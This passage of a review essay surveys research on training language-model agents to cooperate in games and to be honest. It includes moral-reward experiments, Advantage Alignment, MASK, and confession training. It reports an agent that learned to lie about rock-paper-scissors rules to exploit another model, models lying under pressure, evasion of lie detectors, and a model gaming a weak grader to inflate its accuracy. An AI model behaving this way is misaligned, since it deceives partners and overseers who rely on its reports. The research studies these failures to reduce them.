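Gemma's original training data probably included discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so the model could have repeated what people usually write about it. The prompt therefore described the payoffs without naming the game and called the two choices "action1" and "action2". It also included both players' actions from the previous round. The model could write only two tokens, enough to name an action but not to reason in words. An answer that named neither action received a reward of −6.

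The researchers used proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes a model in small steps. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, each starting from a randomly chosen previous round. In the main runs, the model then played five rounds against tit-for-tat, a fixed program that repeats the other player's last move. In other runs, two Gemma models learned while playing each other.

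### What each reward should teach

Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards. In the table, r<sub>i</sub> is the model's payoff and r<sub>j</sub> its partner's, and a "betrayal" means defecting on a partner that cooperated in the previous round. The last two columns show how much more reward the model gets for cooperating than for defecting under the standard payoffs. These differences are the same whatever the partner does in the current round.

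| Reward | Formula | Partner last cooperated | Partner last defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game payoff | r<sub>i</sub> | −1 | −1 |
| Betrayal penalty | −3 for a betrayal, otherwise 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Summed payoffs | r<sub>i</sub> + r<sub>j</sub> | +2 | +2 |
| Payoff with penalty | r<sub>i</sub>, minus 3 for a betrayal | +2 | −1 |

Training the model on its own game payoff should teach it to defect. Training it on the sum of both players' payoffs, which the researchers call a utilitarian reward, should teach it to cooperate with everyone. A partner that always defects would then get 4 every round, while the model would get 0.

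The betrayal penalty represents deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules rather than results. It permits defecting after the opponent defects but doesn't encourage it, because the model gets 0 whether it then cooperates or defects. Adding the game payoff to the reward gives the model a reason to defect in response, so it should play tit-for-tat, cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection. Against a constant defector, such a model would be exploited only in the first round, like the fishing crew that made a contingent promise.

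The rewards also require different information. To sum the payoffs, a designer must know the partner's payoff in every round, but to penalize betrayal, the designer needs only a record of the partner's last move.

### What the models learned

Models trained on the game payoff learned to defect, even though constant defection scores less than constant cooperation against a tit-for-tat partner. Over five rounds with a partner that opens with cooperation, constant defection earns 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 points, while constant cooperation earns 15. Training probably rewarded each answer only for its own round, so the model couldn't learn that defecting now makes the partner defect in the next round.

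With the betrayal penalty, models soon avoided betrayals almost 100% of the time. They also came to prefer cooperation in general, although the penalty gives them no reason to cooperate with a partner that has just defected. This may be because they trained against tit-for-tat, which keeps cooperating with a model that cooperates and so gives it little practice at responding to defection.

Summed payoffs led to mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat. Models trained on the payoff with the penalty avoided betrayals but cooperated only about half the time, as expected from the table. Two tit-for-tat players keep cooperating if both cooperated in the random starting round, keep defecting if both defected, and otherwise take turns defecting. When two Gemma models trained together, the results were similar, except that models with summed payoffs or the combined reward defected slightly more.

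Tennant and colleagues also tried to undo selfish training. They trained models on the game payoff for 500 episodes, then on the betrayal penalty or summed payoffs for another 500. The models cooperated more after the switch, but not as much as models trained on a moral reward throughout. The researchers attribute the gap to the shorter moral training.

The betrayal penalty may also have been slow to take effect because a model that always defects rarely has a cooperating opponent to betray. From the third round of each episode, tit-for-tat copies the model's defections, so the penalty no longer applies. If both players' starting moves are random, such a model incurs the penalty in only one round in five on average, whereas summed payoffs favor cooperation in every round. In later tests, however, the retrained models played much like those given only moral training.

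### Transfer to other games

For the tests, the researchers stopped the training and renamed the actions "action3" and "action4". Each model played ten episodes of five rounds against a partner that chose at random. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the games were the Stag Hunt, Chicken and two others:

- Bach or Stravinsky, where two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers;
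- Defective Coordination, where the pair does best if both choose the action that counts as defecting.

Models trained with the betrayal penalty almost never betrayed a cooperator in any of the five games. After a partner defected, they mostly defected too, so they roughly played tit-for-tat.

Models trained on summed payoffs almost always cooperated, whatever the game and whatever their partner had just done. The pair's total payoff came closer to the maximum in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, but fell further short in the three coordination games, especially Defective Coordination. If mutual defection in that game paid each player 4 and mutual cooperation paid each player 1, a model that had learned to maximize the total would defect, but these models kept cooperating.

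A model that always cooperates is also easier to exploit than one that plays tit-for-tat. With the standard payoffs and a random partner, the cooperator averages 1.5 per round and its partner 3.5, while a tit-for-tat player and its partner average 2 each. A random partner doesn't try to exploit the model, however, and Tennant and colleagues did not test their models against opponents trained to do so. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) ran such tests, and it includes agents trained on summed rewards.

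### A rule or a habit

Training with the betrayal penalty seems to have taught a rule that carries over, but the rule is easy to transfer. It depends only on the partner's last move, not the payoffs, so a model can follow it by repeating that move, without understanding the new game. Maximizing the total payoff requires a model to read the payoffs and compare sums, and this behavior did not carry over to Defective Coordination.

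The apparent constant cooperation may even be a preference for the lower-numbered label. The test labels were new, but the lower number still meant cooperating, as it had in training, so a model that had learned to choose the lower number would have appeared cooperative in every game.

Two other tests make this explanation more plausible. In one, Tennant and colleagues brought back the training labels but swapped their meanings, so that "action1" meant defecting. The models' behavior changed, and the researchers conclude that the models had learned fixed meanings for the labels and couldn't reason about them in reverse. In the other, models trained with the labels reversed from the start learned in much the same way. Models can thus learn to associate cooperation with either label, but they may be unable to reverse the association afterward.

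The other test used three unrelated prompts that asked for "action1" or "action2" without giving payoffs. The models tended to choose as they had in the prisoner's dilemma, especially when a prompt mentioned a game or another agent's previous action. Tennant and colleagues describe these choices as consistent with the models' moral values. But without payoffs, neither action helps or harms anyone, so a habit tied to the labels is a simpler explanation. Shuffling the labels between training prompts would make such a habit useless.

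*Pedagogical Games* provides more encouraging evidence that moral rewards can have effects beyond games. Fine-tuning a model on numerical games with no moral language reduced its harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments with unrelated content. This happened only when the model had trained on repeated public goods games, so the choice of game seems to matter as well as the reward.

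### Moral dilemmas in words

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, object that Tennant and colleagues trained for many steps and tested on games similar to the training game, which makes it hard to show that the models generalized. They also criticize training only the final choice and not the reasoning behind it. They trained a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on written dilemmas, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again.

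An and Du's dataset has 680 dilemmas with two options each. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the option favored by each of three ethical theories: utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics (judging an action by what it shows about a person's character). An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, used 119 for training and held out 50 for testing. They trained a separate model for each theory. A model received 3 points for choosing the option its theory favored, −1 for the other option and −3 for an unclear answer. It could receive up to 2 more points for using the theory's vocabulary in its reasoning.

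Each model received three scores, adding up to 1, for how well its choices fit each theory. Training for utilitarianism raised that theory's score on the held-out dilemmas from 0.207 to 0.964, and training for deontology raised its score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics did not raise its score above the starting value of 0.586.

The scoring formula magnifies differences between the theories, so these scores are not percentages of correct choices. An and Du also report the best score each model reached during training, measured on the same 50 dilemmas. The deontology score peaked halfway through training and then fell, so a developer without those test results might have ended up with a weaker model.

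An and Du's objection partly applies to their own test. The held-out dilemmas were new to the models but came from the same collection and had the same format, and a preference for one option label could help here too. The first option was marked as the deontological choice in about 75% of dilemmas but as the utilitarian choice in only 59%. Because the theories disagreed on just a quarter of the dilemmas, the utilitarian choice was probably the second option in at least four-fifths of those disagreements. A model could therefore have raised its utilitarian score considerably by learning to prefer the second option. The test also provides no evidence about exploitation, because nobody responds to the model's choice in a written dilemma.

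### Training on worked examples

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) calculated the best strategy under an economic utility function, wrote out the reasoning, and trained GPT-4o to reproduce it, without using reinforcement learning. GPT-4o had still cooperated at high rates when it was only prompted to be self-interested.

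They made two agents, each from 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. The payoffs differed in every example. An agent had to say what it would do if it moved first, if its partner had cooperated, and if its partner had defected. The examples for the self-interested agent maximized its own expected payoff, U(x, y), where x is its strategy and y the strategy it expects from its partner. Those for the "Kantian" agent maximized

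(1 − κ) × U(x, y) + κ × U(x, x),

with κ set to 0.5. The second term is what the agent would earn if its partner used the same strategy, which is a version of Kant's test of whether one could want everybody to act the same way.

With the standard payoffs and the expectations used in training, the Kantian formula favors cooperating when moving first and copying the other player's move when moving second. The agent can therefore protect itself from a defector only when it moves second. If both players moved at the same time, an agent with κ above one third would cooperate even with a player it knew would defect, while an inequity-averse agent would defect.

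Lu and colleagues tested the agents with six sets of payoffs in each of three games. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

| Share of choices | People | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Kantian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
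| Returns money in a trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The Kantian agent did respond to payoffs in the game it was trained on. In one version, a player who defected on a cooperator got 90 and the cooperator got 10, while mutual cooperation gave each player 45. One-sided defection therefore produced a larger total (100 rather than 90), and the formula favored defecting after cooperation. The agent returned cooperation only 32% of the time in this version, compared with 100% in the other five.

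The self-interested agent followed its formula when it moved second, but always cooperated when it moved first. Cooperating first would earn it 27.5 on average and defecting about 50, given its stated expectations of its partner in the same version of the game. Lu and colleagues suggest that it cooperated because the training data contained many examples in which cooperating first was the best choice. Like Gemma, the agent may have learned a frequent answer instead of the principle behind it.

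The researchers didn't report a match between the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma, but the strategies in the table imply the result. With the standard payoffs, both would earn about 3 when the self-interested agent moved first. When the Kantian agent moved first, it would earn 0 and the self-interested agent 4. If each moved first half the time, the self-interested agent would average about 3.5 and the Kantian agent about 1.5.

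### Where the utility functions stopped predicting behavior

The training transferred unevenly to the other two games. In the trust game, a self-interested player that has received an investment should keep everything, but the self-interested agent returned money more than half the time. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, both get 10. Accepting any offer above 10 is therefore the better choice under both agents' formulas. When the offer was 15, the original GPT-4o accepted 54% of the time, the Kantian agent 2%, and the self-interested agent never, so training moved both agents further from the better choice on this offer.

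Lu and colleagues also asked the agents how likely they would be to buy a self-driving car that sacrifices its passengers when this saves more lives. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Kantian agent averaged 66 when a family member was riding with it and 67 when a coworker was. The self-interested agent averaged 20 with a family member and 87.5 with a coworker. They interpret this gap as self-interest responding to personal stakes. However, with a family member aboard, the self-interested agent gave a score of 0 to a car that always protects its passengers, even though the agent itself would have been a passenger.

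The last test was a pricing game in which two sellers set prices over 300 rounds. Here cooperation between agents means keeping prices high at the customers' expense. Self-interested sellers in a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93. These are the average prices over the last 20 rounds:

| Pair of sellers | Told to protect long-run profit | Told that undercutting raises sales |
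|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Kantian agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The Kantian formula doesn't explain why the Kantian agents charged less than the self-interested agents under both sets of instructions, although Lu and colleagues consider the low prices consistent with Kantian preferences. The formula counts only the seller's profit, so a seller that considers what it would earn if both charged the same price has a reason to charge more. With κ at 0.5, two such sellers would settle at about 1.71 in a single round, well above the self-interested price.

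When a Kantian agent faced a self-interested one under the long-run instructions, the Kantian agent charged 1.68 on average and the self-interested agent charged 1.66. At those prices, the self-interested agent would earn about 7% more than the Kantian one. Each pairing had at most three runs, so a gap this small could be due to chance.

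## Cooperative language models facing opponents trained for self-interest

Tennant and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models against partners that moved at random. An opponent that learns from the game's payoffs is a harder test, because it can discover how much exploitation a cooperative model will tolerate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports such tests on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained some agents on their own payoffs, some on the sum of both players' payoffs, and some with a method designed to produce reciprocity, then paired them with one another.

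### Three games

The simplest of the three games is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 instead of the standard 4, and the prompt labels the actions A and B so that models are less likely to recognize the game.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players can see all the values. Both then state how many of each item they want to keep. If their claims for one kind of item add up to more than 10, they share those items in proportion to their claims.

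Trust-and-Split adds private information and messages. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player holds a different hand from rock-paper-scissors and sees only its own. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both submit their claims at the same time. The game reveals the hands and claims before the next round.

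Suppose Alice has paper and Bob has rock. Alice writes that she has paper, and Bob replies that he has rock, so both know the coins are worth more to Alice. If she claims all ten and he claims none, she earns 100 and he earns nothing. If Bob also claims all ten, they get five each, which earns Bob 5 and reduces Alice's earnings to 50.

Alice should claim everything in either case, so only the player with the losing hand has a real choice. It can yield by claiming nothing, or grab by claiming all ten. Each player has the winning hand about half the time, which gives these average payoffs per round:

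| | Partner yields | Partner grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 50 | 25 |
| Grab | 52.5 | 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which grabbing gains an agent only 2.5 but costs its partner 25.

### Greed after ordinary reinforcement learning

The researchers first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximize their own payoffs, with copies of the same model playing both roles. Every family became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started out more cooperative but drifted toward defection. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly scored higher than greedy players before becoming greedy themselves, while Llama and Gemma went straight from low scores to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, agents learned to claim as much as possible of every item, even those worth more to their partner.

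Gemma also learned to defect in Tennant and colleagues' experiment, but that training probably ignored rewards from later rounds. The training here counted them, so shortsightedness alone doesn't explain the greed. When both agents are greedy, one that yields on its own loses reward, and its partner doesn't tend to yield in return.

In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins, so agents can be honest about facts without showing restraint in their actions. A reward for truthful statements would not have penalized these messages, and neither would a consistency reward, as long as the agents made no promises about their claims. The agents also lost nothing by telling the truth, because a partner that always claims ten coins will do so whatever it hears.

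### Learning to lie to a trusting model

A player gains by lying when its partner acts on what it hears. A player with the losing hand gets five coins by grabbing, but gets all ten if it convinces its partner that the partner's hand lost.

The researchers trained an agent to maximize its own payoff against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was not being trained. The agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, in part by misstating the rules of rock-paper-scissors to claim that it had the winning hand. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false claim, and its reasoning dealt with arithmetic rather than possible deception. The researchers had set GPT-OSS-120B to a low reasoning effort, so it might have detected the lie with more reasoning.

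A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began to exploit GPT-5 nano in the same way after about 150 training steps, and the gap between their rewards kept growing. The cost of querying GPT-5 nano limited this test to a single run. Neither opponent could learn from its losses between games, which gave the smaller model a large advantage.

### Exploiting agents trained on summed rewards

The next table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split. A "cooperator" is an agent trained on summed rewards, and a "self-interested" agent is trained on its own payoff. Advantage Alignment is the method designed to produce reciprocity.

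| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Self-interested | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Self-interested | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Cooperators earned almost the maximum of 50 with each other but 17.5 against self-interested agents. That is well below the 27.5 each side gets when both grab, and even below the 25 an agent should get if it yields only with the losing hand, so the cooperators probably also gave up some coins when they had the winning hand.

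The self-interested agents earned 50.6 this way, only 0.7 more than cooperators earned with each other, and reduced their partners' earnings by 32.4. That small gain was enough incentive because their training did not account for the partner's loss.

### How Advantage Alignment produces reciprocity

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) developed advantage alignment for small neural networks. The method is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its actions will change its partner's behavior. An earlier method, LOLA, did this by simulating the partner's next learning step, which requires far too much computation for a language model.

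An "advantage" is the difference between the reward that follows an action and the reward the agent would normally expect. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, so that the agent's action in round t gets the credit

A<sub>t</sub> + βγ × P<sub>t</sub> × (γA<sub>t−1</sub> + γ²A<sub>t−2</sub> + …).

A<sub>t</sub> is the agent's own advantage in this round, and P<sub>t</sub> is its partner's. The sum in parentheses measures how well earlier rounds went for the agent. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the whole second term. Because that term is a product, its effect depends on whether the two parts have the same sign:

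| | Action helps the partner | Action hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rounds went well for the agent | More likely | Less likely |
| Earlier rounds went badly for the agent | Less likely | More likely |

The agent therefore learns to return good treatment and retaliate against bad treatment. With the standard payoffs, an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. Let w be βγ times the sum in parentheses. If we ignore effects on later rounds, cooperating gets more credit than defecting when 3w is greater than 1, or w is above one third. During training, the agent acts as if it gave its partner's payoff a weight of w, which is positive after good rounds and negative after bad ones. Training on summed rewards fixes this weight at 1, so the agent keeps helping a partner that exploits it.

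Duque and colleagues derive the second term by assuming only that the partner favors actions that bring it more reward. They don't assume that the agent cares about its partner. If the agent is generous after rounds in which it did well, its partner gains by treating it well. The training still requires the partner's payoffs, as training on summed rewards does.

Duque and colleagues also prove that the second term has no effect once both agents are in equilibrium. Constant mutual defection is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, so the method can steer agents away from it early in training but can't move them out once they reach it.

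### How well it worked

Language models trained with Advantage Alignment learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In the game Split No-Comm, they earned about 86% of the reward from full cooperation. In one example from Trust-and-Split, Bob claimed all ten coins with the losing hand, and Alice, the trained agent, did the same to him in the next round. Alice went back to yielding when Bob did.

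The scores against self-interested agents are close to those expected for a tit-for-tat player. Over ten rounds, a tit-for-tat player yields to a greedy partner only in the first round, and only if it has the losing hand, so it should average 27.25 per round and its partner 30. The trained agents averaged 26.2 and their partners 30.0.

Those opponents had not trained against Advantage Alignment agents, so they had no chance to find a weakness. The researchers therefore trained new self-interested learners against fixed Advantage Alignment agents in Trust-and-Split. The learners ended up cooperating because the agents' reciprocity made cooperation the highest-scoring response. This is much stronger evidence that the agents resist exploitation than a good score against an opponent that always defects. However, the researchers tested only the six of eight agents that had learned to cooperate.

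Two of the eight agents became greedy during training. The researchers attribute the failed runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to write its answers and those the training algorithm calculated, which corrupted the updates and eventually the model's language. If the greedy agents earned 27.5 with copies of themselves, the six successful ones must have averaged about 46 to produce the overall score of 41.6. Training also diverged with Olmo3, another model family.

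The strength of the second term, β, also needs tuning. If β is too small, agents become greedy. If it is too large, an agent can earn credit by making its own earlier rounds go badly and then hurting its partner, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. With β set to zero, agents became greedy even though they still practiced against their own past versions, so that practice alone did not teach them to cooperate.

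Advantage Alignment agents also somewhat exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 while the cooperators earned 37.1. The two greedy agents of the eight could account for the entire gap. If they did as well against cooperators as the self-interested agents in the table, which earned 50.6 to the cooperators' 17.5, the other six averaged about 43 and their partners about 44. Even so, the training gives agents little reason to avoid exploiting a partner that never retaliates.

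### Whether reciprocity can replace a social preference

Agents can learn to reciprocate without any special term in their reward. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on their own payoffs in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs, each with its own randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round.

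The learners came to cooperate with each other, but they defected when the researchers removed the simple programs or told the agents who their partner was. Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps. Varied partners teach an agent to work out whom it is playing and adapt during the game. A partner can extort an agent that adapts, rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When two learners try to extort each other, each pushes the other toward cooperation.

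Practicing with varied partners did not help the learner in Madhushani and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, but unlike many of the programs here, none of those partners responded to what the learner did.

An agent can use the same ability to influence a partner to exploit it. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, had two copies of Gemma-2-2b play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One copy, the "shaper", updated its policy only after its partner had gone through five rounds of learning, so its training rewarded it for steering what the partner learned. Two ordinary learners ended up scoring 1 each per round, but the shaper scored 3.96 and its partner 0.10. The shaper kept its partner cooperating while gradually reducing its own cooperation.

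Garcia Segura and colleagues then added a bonus to the shaper's payoffs so that it did best when both players cooperated. The shaper now led its partner to mutual cooperation, earning 5.88 (including the bonus) to the partner's 2.86. They also considered giving the shaper the sum of both payoffs, but with those payoffs the stable outcome is for the shaper to cooperate and its partner to defect.

These results suggest that reciprocity protects an agent and gives others a reason to cooperate, while a social preference determines how the agent treats a partner it could safely exploit. The kind of preference also matters. With the standard payoffs, a bonus above 1 for mutual cooperation favors cooperating with a cooperator and defecting on a defector, while summed payoffs do not favor this combination.

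Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, combine the two in small networks. Their agent learns one policy that gives its partner's reward positive weight and another that gives it negative weight, like the Sanctioning Agents in Diplomacy. It switches between them based on how cooperative its partner has been. It never sees the partner's rewards, so it estimates them from the rewards it would receive in the partner's position. A single such agent led ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The method covers only two-player games and assumes that both players have the same actions and rank the outcomes the same way.

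Language models also earn lower payoffs when they cooperate regardless of what their opponents do. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) gave nine models social dilemmas with a moral side, such as whether to violate users' privacy to beat a competitor. Describing the dilemmas in moral rather than neutral terms raised GPT-4o-mini's cooperation from 33% to 76% but cut its payoff from 68% to 24% of the available range. Half of the opponents always cooperated and half always defected, so a model that ignored them would match their previous move about 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini matched it 53% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded much more to its opponents, matching it 76% of the time.

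### Contracts, mediators and reputations

A developer can train only its own agents. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, object that cooperative fine-tuning relies on every user or developer choosing to use it. They tested ways of changing the game so that even selfish agents have a reason to cooperate:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
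- **Reputation:** Partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's recent record.
- **Mediation:** Players can let a mediator choose their actions under a published rule, such as cooperating only if everyone has delegated.
- **Contracts:** Players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each does.

The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. Six models, each told to maximize its own points, played four social dilemmas in every combination. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

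| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. In theory, all the mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, so the wide differences between their results reflect how well the models used them. Reputation was the least effective. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, so there was no reason to build a good reputation. This is a problem for designs like Krellner and Han's, which rely on reputation to expose promise-breakers.

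Contracts produced the most cooperation in the equal mix but divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got 114% of the gain from full cooperation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 56% and GPT-4o got 45%. An agent can therefore lose out under a contract that everyone keeps. Contracts also require someone to enforce the payments, and mediation requires a mediator everyone trusts. Trained reciprocity needs neither, but it gives an agent little protection in a single meeting with a stranger, because the agent has no later round in which to retaliate.

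The result for repetition seems to conflict with the greedy behavior that ordinary reinforcement learning produced in repeated games. The difference may arise because *CoopEval* selected among finished models, some of which already responded to their partners' behavior, and favored those that did well together. A learning agent has to discover reciprocity while its partner is changing, and may settle into mutual defection first. Tewolde and colleagues did not include agents trained to exploit the others, so their simulation doesn't show whether cooperation would last against an opponent like the one that learned to deceive GPT-OSS-120B.

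## Honesty training for language models and its reach to promises

Like the greedy agents in Trust-and-Split, a model can be honest about facts and still be a bad partner. If such a model ran one of the fishing boats, honesty training could teach it any of three things:

- to state what it believes, such as how many fish are left in the bay;
- to report what it did, such as how much it caught last season;
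- to do what it said it would do, such as hold back after pledging to.

Most honesty training methods train models to state their beliefs or report their actions. No published study appears to have measured how often a model keeps its promises before and after such training, so any effect on promise-keeping has to be inferred from the methods' design and from tests of other behavior.

Honesty training could help models keep promises because a promise describes the speaker's plan, and a model that has learned not to contradict its beliefs may also stop misdescribing its plans. In about four fifths of the broken announcements in Shi and colleagues' games, the agent had already privately planned to do something other than what it announced. An agent that always announced its real plan would have avoided these cases, but it could have done so by announcing the selfish plan. It would also still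 have broken its word whenever it changed its mind after the announcement.

Truthful reports could help when partners meet repeatedly and can't see what the other does. Suppose a crew holds back as long as the other crew reports doing the same. Over ten seasons, an agent that keeps its pledge earns 30. If it overfishes in the first season and admits it, both crews overfish from then on, and the agent earns only 13: 4 in the first season and 1 in each of the other nine. An agent that always reports truthfully therefore has a selfish reason to keep its pledge until the last season. But an agent that overfishes every season and denies it earns 40, so training on the game's payoffs would favor lying, and truthful reports can support a promise only if the agent stays honest despite that incentive.

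### Separating lies from mistakes

A false answer may be a lie or a mistake, and many tests of truthfulness count both. A model can then appear more honest just because it knows more. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes, made so that the listener will accept it as true. Their test has three steps:

1. A prompt gives the model a reason to say something false about a checkable fact, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal.
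2. The researchers ask about the same fact three times without any pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
3. A second model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares them. A claim under pressure that contradicts the belief is a lie, while a belief that contradicts the facts is a mistake.

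When the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. On the full set of 1,500 examples, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. All of these models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the scores are poor evidence about current models. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that developers have reported MASK results for only a few newer models.

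MASK does not count an evasive answer as a lie. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or lacked a consistent belief in at least 27%. A model could get a perfect score by never committing to anything, much as an agent can avoid a consistency penalty by making vague announcements.

Ren and colleagues also tried two simple remedies on the older Llama-2 models, and neither came close to eliminating lies. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for the smaller model and 8.8 for the larger one. Training the models' internal activations to resemble those that an honesty instruction produces raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively.

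A version of MASK for promises would need one more measurement, the model's action. Researchers could ask a model neutrally what it would do in a game, have it announce its move to a partner who might be worth deceiving, and then record what it does. A gap between the neutral answer and the announcement would indicate an insincere promise. If only the action differed, the model would have broken a sincere promise. Honesty training might reduce the first kind of failure without affecting the second.

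### Training on one subject and testing on another

Honesty training is more useful if it carries over to subjects that the training examples don't cover. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) trained only on the honest replies in two kinds of examples. In one, the model's instructions encourage deception but it answers honestly. In the other, the model has already deceived somebody and then admits it. Both kinds put the model in a situation where it might otherwise lie, so they leave more to correct than questions it already answers truthfully.

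The test used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political subjects. Two Qwen3 models often made false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered correctly, which suggests they had learned the facts. Training on unrelated honesty examples was among the methods that most reliably increased truthful answers to 90 questions about such subjects, although some false answers remained. This is fairly strong evidence of transfer, because nobody had created the models' dishonesty for the experiment.

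In November 2025, Anthropic published a broader comparison of honesty methods, using models that researchers had deliberately made dishonest. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a short summary of that work, general honesty training was one of the most effective methods, raising the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65% across five test settings.

An improvement of this sort doesn't prove that a model has learned to value honesty. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment that trained models on texts that guessed an author's sex and ended in either a true or a false answer. The researchers then gave the models several unrelated tests, including MASK and the questions used by Casademunt and colleagues. Training on true answers and training on false ones changed the models' answers about censored subjects in the same way.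 The training examples were unlike Casademunt and colleagues', so the experiment doesn't overturn their result, but it shows why a study of honesty training needs a comparison group trained on lies in the same format.

Rewarding models for passing a lie detector is riskier because they may learn to fool it, as *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) finds. Detectors may also fail on unfamiliar lies. In research Anthropic published in August 2026, detectors trained to spot lies did little better in some new cases than a model prompted to spot them.

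All these tests concern statements of fact, and most consist of questions with a single answer. In a negotiation, an agent can mislead its partner over several messages without saying anything false. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared five measures of deception with human ratings of dialogues. "Belief misalignment", which concerns what the listener ends up believing, correlated most strongly with the ratings, at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. The researchers then used reinforcement learning over whole dialogues to reduce deception. Like guilt aversion, a reward based on the listener's beliefs requires estimating what the listener thinks.

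### Rewarding a model for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training aimed at truthful reports. The method keeps the reward for a report separate from the reward for the work:

1. The model answers a request, and the training scores the answer as usual for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
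3. A separate grading model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
4. That score affects only how the model learns to confess and never changes the reward for the original answer.

The model therefore loses no reward by admitting to a shortcut and gains none by denying it. Although the grader often can't verify whether the model broke an instruction, OpenAI suggests that the method works because a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that a grader would accept.

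The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke misbehavior. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases. The share of its violations that went unconfessed depends on how often it misbehaved, and would be 22% if it broke instructions in 20% of cases but 5.5% if it broke them in 80%. The 4.4% average doesn't show how much the training contributed, since a model may confess reasonably well without it.

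A second experiment is more informative because the training encouraged cheating. The researchers graded both the model's answers and its confessions with a weak grader that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. Although it could have learned to fool the grader in its confessions too, by the end of training it confessed almost every time it had failed to follow the instructions.

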